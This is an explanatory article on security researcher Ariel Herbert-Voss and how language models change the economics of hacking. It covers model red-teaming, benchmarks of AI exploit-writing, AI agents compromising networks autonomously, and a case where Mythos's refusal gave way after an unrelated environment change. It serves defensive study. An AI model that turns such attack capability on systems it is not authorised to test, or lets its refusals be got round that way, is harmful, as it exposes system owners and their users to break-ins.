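# Ariel Herbert-Voss on AI-enabled hacking and the balance between attackers and defenders

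## Who is Ariel Herbert-Voss, and why did early language models raise the alarm?

Ariel (Ari) Herbert-Voss is a computer security researcher who joined OpenAI in 2019 as its first security research hire. In 2023 Herbert-Voss co-founded RunSybil, which sells AI agents that test customers' live systems by attacking them. Herbert-Voss has argued in interviews and conference talks that language models make it much cheaper to attack computer systems, and that defenders should therefore be the first to use them that way.

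The RunSybil team told Will Knight of *Wired* that hackers could gain the upper hand in the near term, because hackers write code and take actions on computers, and models are getting better at both. But Herbert-Voss pushed back against predictions of fully autonomous cyberattacks in an April 2026 keynote at Black Hat Asia, a security conference. According to daily.dev's summary of the talk, people still have to validate what a model finds and judge what it means in the real world, and defenders can respond to the surge in offensive AI by adopting practices that are long overdue.

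### Terms, with one small company as the example

Suppose a firm of sixty accountants has a website where clients upload documents, a login page for staff, and a server that holds everybody's tax returns. The login page lets a person reset a password without proving that the account is theirs. This is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its configuration that someone could misuse to gain access or cause harm. An *exploit* is a working method or program that uses the flaw. A vulnerability can exist in a system for years before anyone writes an exploit for it.

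The firm can pay for a *penetration test*, in which outsiders try to break in and report what they find. A bigger company may keep a *red team*, a group that plays the attacker against its own organization or a client. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) explains that defenders use both to exploit their own weaknesses first, so that they can predict real attacks and strengthen the right places. The work has been slow and expensive. Fortune (2026) put a conventional mock attack at about $30,000 and two weeks, though the figure comes from an article about a startup that wants to replace such tests.

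*Uplift* is how much an AI model adds to what a person could do without it, and it varies from person to person. A would-be thief who could never have written the exploit alone may become able to write it, while a professional with ten years' practice may only write it faster.

The accountants can use the same model to find the same flaw, so even if the model helps thieves a lot, the thieves won't necessarily come out ahead. The outcome depends on the *offense-defense balance*, which is whether a technology does more to make attacking or defending easier and more effective. People in the field disagree about which side AI favors. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, in *The Defender's Window*, expects attackers to find longstanding flaws in many existing systems soon, but argues that AI will also make those flaws much easier to find and fix, and may end up favoring defenders. A 2026 discussion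 on the podcast ChinaTalk made the case that AI had favored defenders so far.

### From Harvard to OpenAI

*AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire* (Goldman, 2026) gives the fullest account of Herbert-Voss's early career, mostly as Herbert-Voss tells it. Herbert-Voss grew up in a mostly Mormon community in Utah, got into the online hacker scene in middle and high school, and backed away when friends "started getting arrested". Herbert-Voss then began a PhD at Harvard on machine learning and ways to make algorithms more efficient, but left without finishing it, convinced that training larger models with more data and computing power would give them powerful new capabilities.

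In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. Herbert-Voss sent "a couple of hacker demos" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jack Clark, then its head of policy and later a co-founder of Anthropic. Both were reportedly worried about misuse and asked Herbert-Voss to come and do security research at OpenAI.

OpenAI was already nervous about the model. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain that the company published the smallest of four versions in February and held back the largest for nine months. Herbert-Voss, still listed at Harvard, is the fifth author. They fear that people will use generated text for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. None of these involves breaking into a computer system, although break-ins often begin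 with a convincing email.

When Solaiman and colleagues monitored online forums, they saw some people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing (messages that trick the reader into giving up a password or opening a harmful file), but nobody writing code to do it. Those who discussed misuse showed a limited grasp of the technology. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threat from less skilled attackers was less immediate than they had thought. They could say much less about governments and sophisticated criminal groups, who do not plan in public. People still argue about the episode. In March 2025, Miles Brundage, the second author of the 2019 report, accused OpenAI of "rewriting history" about how it had approached the launch, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*.

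### The economics of a cyber campaign

Herbert-Voss recalled to Goldman thinking that GPT-2 "changes everything about the economics" of running a cyber campaign. Given what the forum monitoring found, this was premature for GPT-2 itself. It is more interesting as a claim about where language models were heading, and it only requires labor to get cheaper, not AI to invent a new kind of attack.

An attacker who wants money has reason to go after a target when p × G > c, where p is the chance of success, G is the gain if the attack succeeds, and c is the cost of trying. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a thief could get $10,000 out of the accountants. The thief's time is worth $50 an hour, and an attempt by hand takes 40 hours and works one time in twenty.

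| Hypothetical case | Hours of human work | Cost of AI | Total cost | Chance of success | Expected gain | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All by hand | 40 | $0 | $2,000 | 5% | $500 | −$1,500 |
| AI does most of the work | 2 | $20 | $120 | 5% | $500 | +$380 |
| The same, but AI is worse at it | 2 | $20 | $120 | 2% | $200 | +$80 |
| A person must check everything AI does | 10 | $20 | $520 | 5% | $500 | −$20 |

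A thief working by hand needs a target worth more than $40,000 to make a profit ($2,000 divided by 0.05). With AI doing most of the work, that threshold drops to $2,400. Firms worth something between those two amounts used to be safe because robbing them was unprofitable, but they are now profitable targets. The accountants are among them, even though their defenses have not changed. It would not have made sense for them to spend $30,000 on a mock attack to protect against a $10,000 loss that nobody had a reason to inflict.

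In the third row, the AI succeeds less than half as often as the human and the attack still makes money, so showing that a model hacks worse than an expert does not refute the argument. The argument can fail, however, if somebody has to spend ten hours checking the model's work. In that case, shown in the last row, the attack loses money even though most of the saving remains.

The arithmetic leaves out a good deal, including the risk of arrest. It also treats the break-in as the whole business, but a ransomware gang (one that locks up a victim's files and demands payment) also has to negotiate, collect the money and launder it. If breaking in makes up a fifth of a gang's costs, an AI that does it for free cuts those costs by a fifth. One question ChinaTalk took up is whether AI multiplies criminals' returns a hundredfold or by far less.

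A case from October 2026 suggests that the cost of the break-in itself really has collapsed. TechCentral's *This is what an AI-run hacking spree looks like* (2026) reported that AI agents had broken into the websites of more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere, for about $5,000 in model usage. That is roughly $50 a company, the figure in the headline of IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026), which attributed the campaign to a Chinese-speaking hacker. The $5,000 excludes the hacker's own time, and a cheap break-in is not necessarily profitable. Still, $50 is the right order of magnitude for the second row of the table and far from the figure in the first.

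### What OpenAI found when it looked for misuse

Two OpenAI papers from Herbert-Voss's time there record what the company believed about misuse in 2020 and 2021. Both list Herbert-Voss as an author.

The earlier paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), introduced GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. It credits Herbert-Voss by name with the threat analysis of malicious use, so its misuse section is the closest thing to an early statement of Herbert-Voss's views. Brown, Mann and colleagues wrote that many harmful activities are limited by the supply of people who can write well enough, and that a good language model would ease that limit. Attackers of every kind like phishing because it is cheap, easy and profitable, they wrote, and language models would probably make it cheaper still.

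The objection in the last row of the table is that a model's output varies from one run to the next. A disinformation bot that is reliable 99% of the time still needs a person to catch the other 1%, which limits how far the operation can grow. Brown and colleagues had again watched forums where people discuss malware and fraud. They found fewer experiments than in the months after GPT-2 and no successful deployments, and noticed that the talk rose and fell with press coverage. Professional threat analysts told them they had seen no discernible change in how state-backed groups operated. Brown and colleagues judged that the threat from low- and mid-skilled attackers was not immediate, but that better reliability could change this. They expected researchers to eventually build models consistent enough to interest malicious users.

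The other paper is about Codex, a version of GPT that OpenAI trained further on public computer code. Writing programs is much closer to hacking than writing prose is, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested whether Codex could help with hacking in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Herbert-Voss is one of the paper's 58 authors, and its conclusions are the group's. They found that Codex did not "materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development". It was poor at writing complete malicious programs, though it could write parts of one, such as code that encrypts every file in a folder. It had no advantage over an ordinary language model for phishing.

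Codex was worse at finding vulnerabilities. Chen and colleagues compared it with rudimentary scanners, which check source code against a set of rules, and found no case in which Codex gave better or more efficient results. But scanners miss flaws that depend on what a program is for. If the accountants' website shows one client another client's tax return, every line of its code may still obey the rules. Chen and colleagues predicted that sufficiently capable models would excel at finding such flaws.

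In 2026, the Firefox browser received fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, according to LWN's *Firefox*. PolitiFact's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) described a break-in with no human hacker behind it that summer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Both papers were reassuring about the model they examined but warned about its successors, and both judgments look right. The proposed remedy was the weak point. Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI could manage the threat for the time being by limiting how fast customers could use the model and watching for abuse, but warned that these measures might not keep pace as models improved.

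### Leaving OpenAI and founding RunSybil

Herbert-Voss's job at OpenAI included watching for abuse. According to Black Hat's announcement of the 2026 keynote, Herbert-Voss led the red-team work for the GPT-3 and Codex releases. Red-teaming a model means acting as a user who tries to get something harmful out of it. TBPN Digest's *RunSybil raises $40M to automate offensive security* (2026), a summary of an interview with Herbert-Voss, adds that during three years at the company Herbert-Voss built the first system for checking whether paying customers followed the terms of service.

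In the same interview, Herbert-Voss explained the decision to leave. While going through anonymized model outputs, Herbert-Voss came across a request for code to lock a file system. It could have come from a student or from someone building ransomware, and nothing in the request showed which. The file-encrypting code that Codex wrote so easily was ambiguous in the same way. Blocking bad users one at a time looked to Herbert-Voss like whack-a-mole, and OpenAI had no credible answer to what would happen once such people had powerful models. Goldman's version is compatible but emphasizes how quickly offensive abilities could develop once strong models were widely available. In that account, Herbert-Voss had seen this by 2022 and left to start RunSybil as a research project. Both accounts come from Herbert-Voss, who gave them years later, in the week RunSybil announced a funding round.

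Herbert-Voss founded RunSybil in 2023 with Vlad Ionescu, who had led offensive red teams at Meta. Its agent, Sybil, runs penetration tests on live applications around the clock. In March 2026 the company announced $40 million in funding. Khosla Ventures, an early backer of OpenAI, led the round. The other investors included the Anthology Fund, which belongs to Anthropic and the venture firm Menlo Ventures.

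Herbert-Voss therefore has a commercial interest in the argument. RunSybil sells what Herbert-Voss tells defenders to do, and can sell more of it if companies fear cheap AI attacks. The analysis is also close to the company's sales pitch. In a statement from the funding announcement, which Bowden (2026) reproduced in *Enterprise Security Platform RunSybil Raises $40M in Funding*, Herbert-Voss said that traditional testing and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) both "miss huge chunks of your actual attack surface". Some who agree have the same interest. Menlo Ventures' *Agents for Security* makes much the same case for offensive AI, and Menlo has invested in RunSybil. Anthropic makes Mythos, one of the models whose hacking ability Herbert-Voss assesses in public.

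None of this makes the argument wrong, and the commercial interest affects some parts of it more than others. Goldman reports that Sybil finds and exploits vulnerabilities "without humans in the loop". A month later, Herbert-Voss told an audience of potential customers at Black Hat that human expertise remains essential. That claim is awkward for someone selling an autonomous hacking tool, so it deserves more trust than the warnings that help sell one.

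## How much does Herbert-Voss think AI adds to an attacker's abilities?

Herbert-Voss thinks that AI already adds a great deal to an attacker's abilities and will add more with each generation of models, but that people still have to check what it finds. Herbert-Voss explained this view most fully in a keynote at Black Hat Asia on April 24, 2026, "From Prompt Tricks to Autonomous Hackers: The Rise of Agentic Offensive Security". Black Hat advertised the talk with the claim that attacks "can now run continuously at scale and without human intervention". Judging by the published summaries, Herbert-Voss was more cautious in the talk itself.

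### What Mythos could do

Anthropic had announced its Mythos model seventeen days before the keynote. It was so good at hacking that Anthropic first gave it only to selected software makers and defenders, through a program called Project Glasswing.

The biggest change was in writing exploits. Anthropic took vulnerabilities that its earlier model Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, all of them already fixed, and asked both Opus 4.6 and Mythos to turn them into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded 181 times and got partway another 29 times. Models had been getting better at finding bugs for longer. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of cURL, a data-transfer tool used in cars and medical devices, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI models had become noticeably better early in 2026, before Mythos came out.

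Cloudflare, which runs and protects websites for other companies, saw the same difference when it ran Mythos and other leading models in the same harness (the software around a model that gives it tools and checks its results, also called scaffolding). The other models found a fair number of the same bugs. They described interesting bugs and explained why they mattered, but didn't establish whether anyone could exploit them. Mythos also combined minor bugs into a chain.

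Summaries of the keynote differ on how good Herbert-Voss thought Mythos was. daily.dev, condensing a Dark Reading report, describes major gains "only on shallow, low-severity bugs". DigitalToday, relaying a report in The Register, says he called Mythos strong on everything from easily found bugs to complex vulnerabilities. Both could be accurate, since a model can be strong on complex bugs without having improved much on them. Even low-severity bugs can be dangerous in combination. For example, the accountants' website might reveal which staff usernames exist, while a separate flaw allows unlimited guesses at a password. A busy developer might put off fixing either one, but together they could let a thief in. According to daily.dev's summary, Mythos also chains exploits on its own.

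Later models have improved on hard problems too. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the testing company Irregular compared that OpenAI model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

### "Supralinear scaling"

Herbert-Voss attributed Mythos's strength to "supralinear scaling". In DigitalToday's account, doubling data, computing and time was in practice quadrupling language models' capability, whereas researchers had assumed it would improve linearly. At that rate, three doublings would multiply capability by 64, compared with eight under linear growth.

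| Inputs | Capability if growth is linear | Capability on Herbert-Voss's rule | Capability if it doubles with each added unit of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 64 | 128 |
| 16 | 16 | 256 | 32,768 |

The last column shows exponential growth, which people often confuse with the quadratic growth Herbert-Voss described. Quadratic growth is also fast, but much slower in the long run.

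It isn't clear what kind of doubling Herbert-Voss meant. If a developer doubles the number of chips and runs them for twice as long, total computation quadruples. If capability also quadrupled, it would have grown only linearly with computation.

The rule also needs a unit of capability. The number of working exploits looks more promising than a success rate, because a model that already solves 63% of a set of challenges cannot quadruple its score. Mythos produced about 90 times as many working exploits as Opus 4.6, which would take roughly nine and a half times the inputs under Herbert-Voss's rule. But nobody outside Anthropic can check this without knowing each model's inputs.

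Even with that information, counting exploits could mislead. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes the exploit in 0.6% of attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds in 35%, so a model one and a half times as reliable at each step is almost sixty times as successful overall. The overall success rate matters in practice, since a thief only profits from finished exploits, but it is a poor measure of how capability responds to computing power. A better test would plot the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work, against the total computation used to train it.

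Scaling looks much less impressive by other measures. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that successive models in one series each used about 70 times as much computing power as the one before. In most fields, needing 70 times the resources for a visible improvement would be a bad sign. Herbert-Voss's quadratic rule implies that each model should have been 4,900 times as capable as the last. Forethought also cites estimates that computing power grows fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the amount needed to a third. Together, these multiply effective computing power by twelve each year, which under the quadratic rule would multiply capability by 144.

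In Black Hat's post-conference release, carried in TechIntelPro's *Black Hat Asia 2026 Unveils Key Insights on AI Security* (2026), Herbert-Voss says that capabilities scale "super-linearly rather than linearly" but does not mention the factor of four. This looser claim is consistent with the jump in exploit writing, but there is no good evidence that the quadrupling rule is a law.

### From five months to ten hours

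daily.dev's summary has another striking figure, that the time from bug to exploit fell from five months in 2023 to ten hours in 2026. It gives no source, but the numbers closely match the Zero Day Clock, a website that Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig launched with collaborators in March 2026. A description of the project, *Zero Day Clock*, lists averages of 4.9 months for 2023 and 9 hours for 2026.

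The Clock doesn't measure how long it takes to write an exploit. It starts when a vulnerability appears in CVE, the standard public catalog, and stops at the first confirmed attack. An attacker might write the exploit in an afternoon and wait a month to use it, or use it before the catalog entry exists. ZeroDayClock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* gives the following figures, from a slightly different snapshot of the data:

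| Year of catalog number | Vulnerabilities counted | Median days to attack | Average days to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 830 |
| 2022 | 450 | 68 | 263 |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 127 |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 | 53 |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 | 21 |
| 2026 | 44 | 0 | 2.4 |

For these vulnerabilities, the median time from publication to first use by attackers fell from 68 days in 2022 to 5.3 days in 2023, long before Mythos or anything like it. The "five months" comes from a minority that attackers started using much later.

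The average for 2026 also has to be low because, on the day of the keynote, any vulnerability published that year was less than four months old and could not have gone 127 days before the first attack. Attackers will use some of the 2026 vulnerabilities for the first time in 2027 or 2028, which will raise the average. For the 2018 vulnerabilities, there have already been eight years in which such late attacks could occur.

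The 2026 figure varies a lot because it is based on only 44 cases. Tom's Hardware reported an average of just over a day, and StackHawk, a security vendor, later reported minus 23 hours, meaning attacks came before publication on average.

Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, a critique of the project, suspected that its chart showed "more of a data skew than anything else". The site defined its measure as both the time to confirmed exploitation and the time until an exploit was available. CVE doesn't record when a vulnerability first became public, so a late catalog entry can make an attack on a known flaw look like an attack on a secret one. For 2024 the Clock counted 320 vulnerabilities attacked before or at disclosure, while VulnDB, a commercial database that tracks the same events, counted 89. Jericho works on VulnDB and so has an interest in criticizing a rival, but the objection about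 dates is sound. Jericho also thought that language models could be "the game changer" if they made complex exploits much quicker to write.

So the drop from five months to ten hours is poor evidence of what AI adds. Attackers are probably moving faster, but the Clock can't show how much of that is due to AI. A briefing quoted in *Zero Day Clock* says that the damage from exploitation has not grown in proportion. Many of the worst recent incidents began with stolen passwords, deception or a compromised supplier.

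### The GraphQL flaw

Herbert-Voss's best example of a new ability comes from RunSybil's work. As Knight reported in *Wired*, in late 2025 Sybil flagged a problem with a customer's use of GraphQL, a language that applications use to request data. The customer was unknowingly exposing confidential information. To spot this, Sybil had to work out how several systems interacted. Herbert-Voss and Ionescu searched the internet for a description of the flaw and found none. RunSybil later found the same problem at other companies. Herbert-Voss called the discovery "a step change" in what models could do.

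This is a single case, reported by the company that sells the tool. Sybil combines several models with RunSybil's own techniques, so the models may not account for the whole result. A hacker may also have known about the flaw, even though no description of it was found online. Still, Chen and colleagues predicted this sort of discovery in 2021. An attacker with such a tool could look for weaknesses that no public scanner was designed to catch.

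### Fuzzing and the problem of checking

The keynote argues for restraint by comparing AI bug-finding to fuzzing, which finds bugs automatically by feeding a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs. Fuzzing spread in the 2000s and produced more warnings than people could easily handle. People still had to work out which crashes mattered, and attackers did not take over every computer. Herbert-Voss expects AI bug-finding to go the same way. It raises too many alerts, so security experts "will still have plenty to do", according to DigitalToday's quotation from the talk.

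There was good reason at the time to worry about false alarms. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* noted that nobody could tell whether the published examples were typical without knowing the false-alarm rate of Mythos's unfiltered output. The article also predicted that Mythos would do best on software resembling its training data, such as browsers and popular open-source projects, and worst on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking software. If that is right, how much AI helps depends on the target as well as the attacker.

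By the autumn, false alarms had become much less of a problem for some kinds of bug. In October 2026 Anthropic announced the OSS Scanner, which checks open-source projects and sends reports privately to their maintainers. One of those projects was radare2, a toolkit for taking programs apart to see how they work, which one person maintains as a hobby. In *Myths in R2Land* (2026), that maintainer, who writes as pancake, describes receiving 372 reports, each with steps for reproducing the bug. The maintainer tested every one and spotted no false positives, even though the project had already been through years of fuzzing and an earlier round of fixes with OpenAI's tools.

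pancake gives much of the credit to Anthropic's harness, which builds the program, runs it and verifies each finding before reporting it. The harness was doing the checking that Herbert-Voss had assigned to people. But pancake's own security policy calls for fixing known vulnerabilities within 24 hours, which is hard for one person with 372 of them. Stenberg has described something similar on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, where he wrote of a "high volume of high quality security reports flooding in". Fuzzing's problem was too many warnings of uncertain value. These maintainers have too many good ones.

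Human review is still slow at scale. People had reviewed 6,123 of the OSS Scanner's 29,439 candidate bugs, or about a fifth. A reproducible crash also isn't necessarily dangerous, so someone has to decide which bugs put users at risk.

Some bugs are much harder to confirm automatically. When a program mishandles memory, testing tools can often detect the error as it happens. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers bugs that rarely trigger such tools, because the software runs normally while breaking a rule its developers intended. An "oracle" here is an automatic test for whether something has gone wrong. The accountants' website mixing up its clients' tax returns is a logic bug, and a checker can't detect it without the rule that clients should not see each other's returns. Herbert-Voss's argument about human judgment is strongest for flaws like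 these.

The argument about the cost of human checking is weaker for attackers than for defenders. The accountants need to know which of a hundred reports are real and fix all the serious ones, whereas an attacker needs only one that works and can find it by trying them. Failed attempts may attract attention, but they don't take ten hours of an expert's time. If a harness can verify an exploit by itself, it removes most of the checking cost that made the hypothetical attack on the accountants unprofitable.

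### Attacks without people

Herbert-Voss's doubts about fully autonomous attacks soon became outdated. The break-in at Hugging Face happened the same summer without a human hacker behind it, and tests in December went further.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures their attack skills on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 Mythos became the first model to beat the Institute's small, weakly defended range. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the Institute reported that both OpenAI models had compromised a hardened company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had no deliberately planted way in, and both models did original security research to get through it. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra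 was $168, which is less than the cost of four hours of the hypothetical thief's time at $50 an hour.

The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. The Institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A company with staff watching for intruders might have caught the models. But the result still weakens the claim that people are essential to the technical work of a complex break-in. The Institute said it supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model can meet OpenAI's definition of "Critical" by carrying out a new attack strategy from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

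On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and the Centre said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. This fits Herbert-Voss's old argument about the economics of a cyber campaign better than it fits talk of step changes. Models can now do original research, but criminals have little reason to pay for it while so many companies leave familiar flaws unfixed.

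## Would restricting the strongest models hold attackers back?

Restricting a model only holds attackers back if they have no good substitute. At Black Hat Asia, Herbert-Voss argued that a substitute for Mythos already existed, at least for finding bugs. According to DigitalToday's summary, Herbert-Voss claimed that several open-source models, running together in good scaffolding, can perform about as well as Mythos. Most such models are more precisely called *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download their parameters and run them.

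Herbert-Voss wanted an alternative to Mythos because it was expensive and seemed unlikely to be released, so many organizations would have to manage without it. Different models also catch different flaws, so one can find what another misses. Suppose two models each find 40% of the flaws in a program. Together they find 40% if they find the same ones, 80% if they have none in common, and 64% if they overlap only by chance. Using both also produces more false alarms, and Herbert-Voss said that experts were still needed to tune the models and judge their reports.

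One could easily infer that Anthropic was wrong to restrict Mythos, but the published summaries don't record Herbert-Voss saying so. If a match for Mythos is free to download, withholding Mythos delays attackers only briefly, and a criminal group can build the same system as a security team. OpenAI's remedy in the Codex days was to limit customers' use and watch for abuse, but no company can do either with a model running on somebody else's computer. The need for experts slows attackers down, but scaffolding is software, so others can copy a good version once somebody publishes it.

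### The case for holding Mythos back

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing so that software makers could find and fix dangerous bugs first. The company invited dozens of organizations, including Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Nvidia and Cisco (Reevely, 2026, *Anthropic says its latest AI model has found thousands of security holes*). It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

The argument holds even if Mythos is restricted only temporarily. Old software has accumulated undiscovered flaws, and whoever gets the better tool first can look for them first. Once Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, everyone who updates is protected from it, including the sixty accountants, even if they have never heard of Glasswing. Anthropic expects language models to favor defenders eventually, but warns that attackers could benefit in the short term if developers release them carelessly. A delay of a few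 months could therefore help defenders a lot, provided that software makers use the time to find and fix flaws.

Anthropic also could not rely on Mythos's refusals alone to stop attackers. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model refusing to look for vulnerabilities in one project, then agreeing after an unrelated change to the project's environment, even though the code was the same.

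Bruce Schneier, a security writer, and David Lie thought it sensible to start with the biggest vendors. But in their essay on Schneier on Security, they worried about specialized software, such as that in medical devices. They expected Mythos to do worst on this software, but an attacker who knows the field could still make it dangerous there. Glasswing would give those systems no head start, which is a reason to release the model slowly, but their defenders need wider access to use it. Schneier and Lie wanted academics and specialists to have structured access, which would extend use beyond fifty companies without opening the model to everyone.

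By November the head start had led to many more vulnerabilities being found than fixed, at least in open-source software. DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026) gives Anthropic's own count of 5,087 vulnerabilities disclosed to open-source projects, of which 629 had fixes.

### Recognizing a bug, finding it and exploiting it

Recognizing a bug, finding it and building an exploit for it are three different tasks, though people on both sides of this debate often treat them as one. If someone shows a model the forty lines of code that handle the accountants' faulty password reset and asks whether anything is wrong, the model only has to recognize the bug. If it gets the code for the whole website and no hint, it has to find the bug. To build an exploit, it has to produce something that takes over an account.

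A model can be excellent at recognizing flawed code and still be little help in finding it in a large program. If five of a program's 10,000 functions (self-contained pieces of code) are flawed, a model that recognizes all five but wrongly flags one sound function in ten will also produce about 1,000 false alarms.

The best-known evidence for open-weight models concerns their ability to recognize vulnerabilities in code they are shown. It comes from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took bugs that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos, isolated the relevant code, and gave it to small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. Each model answered in a single call, without tools. All eight spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and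 cost 11 cents per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process).

The eight models' results differed on a subtler, 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, a system related to FreeBSD. One model explained the bug fully, another explained most of it, and one that had done perfectly well on FreeBSD described the code as robust. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a writer with a background in penetration testing, the prompt also gave the models a big hint by telling them to consider the operation at fault.

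After a reader objected that one of the models also "found" the FreeBSD bug in the repaired code, Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. They caught the bug in all 18 runs on the flawed code. In 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code, they reported a vulnerability that wasn't there, and only one model was right every time. A repaired function looks much like the flawed one, so this is a harder test than ordinary sound code. The false-alarm rate across a whole program would probably be lower, but it would have to be far lower to be usable. Fort reasonably answers that the system around the model should catch these errors, but the experiment didn't test such a system.

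### Finding bugs without being told where they are

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested models on the same two bugs with less help. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, asked each of five models eight times per bug to find the vulnerability in a whole file. Three were leading closed models, and Semgrep classified the other two as open-source. None of the 80 runs produced a complete, correct finding, and only three named the right function as the main problem and explained part of what was wrong with it. The models did much better when given only the flawed function. In that test, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained part of the mechanism of the FreeBSD bug every time, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-plus did so in six of eight runs.

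This is strong evidence that AISLE's result doesn't carry over to finding bugs. It is weaker evidence against Herbert-Voss, because Semgrep used a plain prompt and ran the models one at a time. Semgrep's results also support one of Herbert-Voss's reasons. When reading whole files, Qwen at least mentioned the right OpenBSD function in all eight runs, while Opus never did. On FreeBSD, Opus mentioned the right function seven times and Qwen once. A team using both models would have had some lead on each bug, but it would also have had many wrong answers to discard.

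*Will It Mythos?* (2026), a programmer's benchmark published on the blog *I've done some things*, shows the gap between recognizing a bug and finding it. It uses nine bugs that Mythos had found, and a bug only qualified if Opus 4.7 could understand it when shown where it was. The models then had to find each bug knowing only which file to start from. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 found four of the nine with no false alarms, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But most models had one try per bug, while Gemma got some extra tries because its software kept crashing. Even ignoring that, four out of nine is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 14% to 79%.

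All of these tests also start from bugs that Mythos is known to have found. Mythos therefore automatically gets a perfect score, and the tests can't include bugs that Gemma would find and Mythos would miss. Even if other models miss some of the bugs Mythos caught, that doesn't show that Mythos finds more overall.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and took a middle position. Among 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. Mythos may not explain the whole rise, because Glasswing had also brought in a lot of money for bug-hunting, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In cURL, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos found one low-severity vulnerability. Epoch AI thought its clearer advantages were fewer false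 alarms and better judgment about which bugs were serious. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* gives Mythos more credit, partly because cURL offers attackers much less to work with than a browser does. It is hard to say which assessment is right on the evidence available by the summer.

### Newer open-weight models

Two results from August 2026 give Herbert-Voss's view more support. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a researcher reports using an open-source framework to find previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. The framework worked with both Anthropic's commercial models and GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. This shows that an open-weight model with good scaffolding can find a bug from start to finish, but not how often it succeeds compared with Mythos.

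Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) compares rates for one kind of flaw, an access-control flaw that lets a user reach somebody else's data by changing an identifier. Four codebases contained 144 confirmed examples. By then, Semgrep could run Mythos inside Anthropic's Claude Security product.

| Model | Share of the 144 flaws found | Share of its reports that were correct |
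|---|---|---|
| Mythos, in Claude Security | 13.9% | 80.0% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 24.4% | 76.3% |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | 16.0% | 82.6% |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 11.7% | 71.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | 38.2% | 76.5% |

GLM 5.2 beat Mythos on both measures and cost $4.29 a run. If it and Kimi K3 found the same flaws only as often as chance would predict, the pair would have found about 36% of the flaws, close to the result for the best closed model in the table. Semgrep didn't test the pair, so this figure only illustrates what Herbert-Voss's proposal might achieve.

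The comparison is imperfect because Claude Security looks for many kinds of vulnerability at once and Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method from the others. It also can't separate Mythos's performance from the effect of Anthropic's harness. That effect could be large, since GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws in one of three harnesses as in another. Semgrep sells its own harness, so it has an interest in concluding that harnesses matter.

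### How much can scaffolding do?

A December 2026 study by Anthropic makes elaborate scaffolding look less impressive. It tested four ways of using a model to find logic bugs, such as the accountants' website mixing up its clients' tax returns. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the results for 21 old bugs, with each method run three times on each bug. In half the tests, the model had to work out from the code which rule the software was breaking, and in the other half the researchers supplied the rule.

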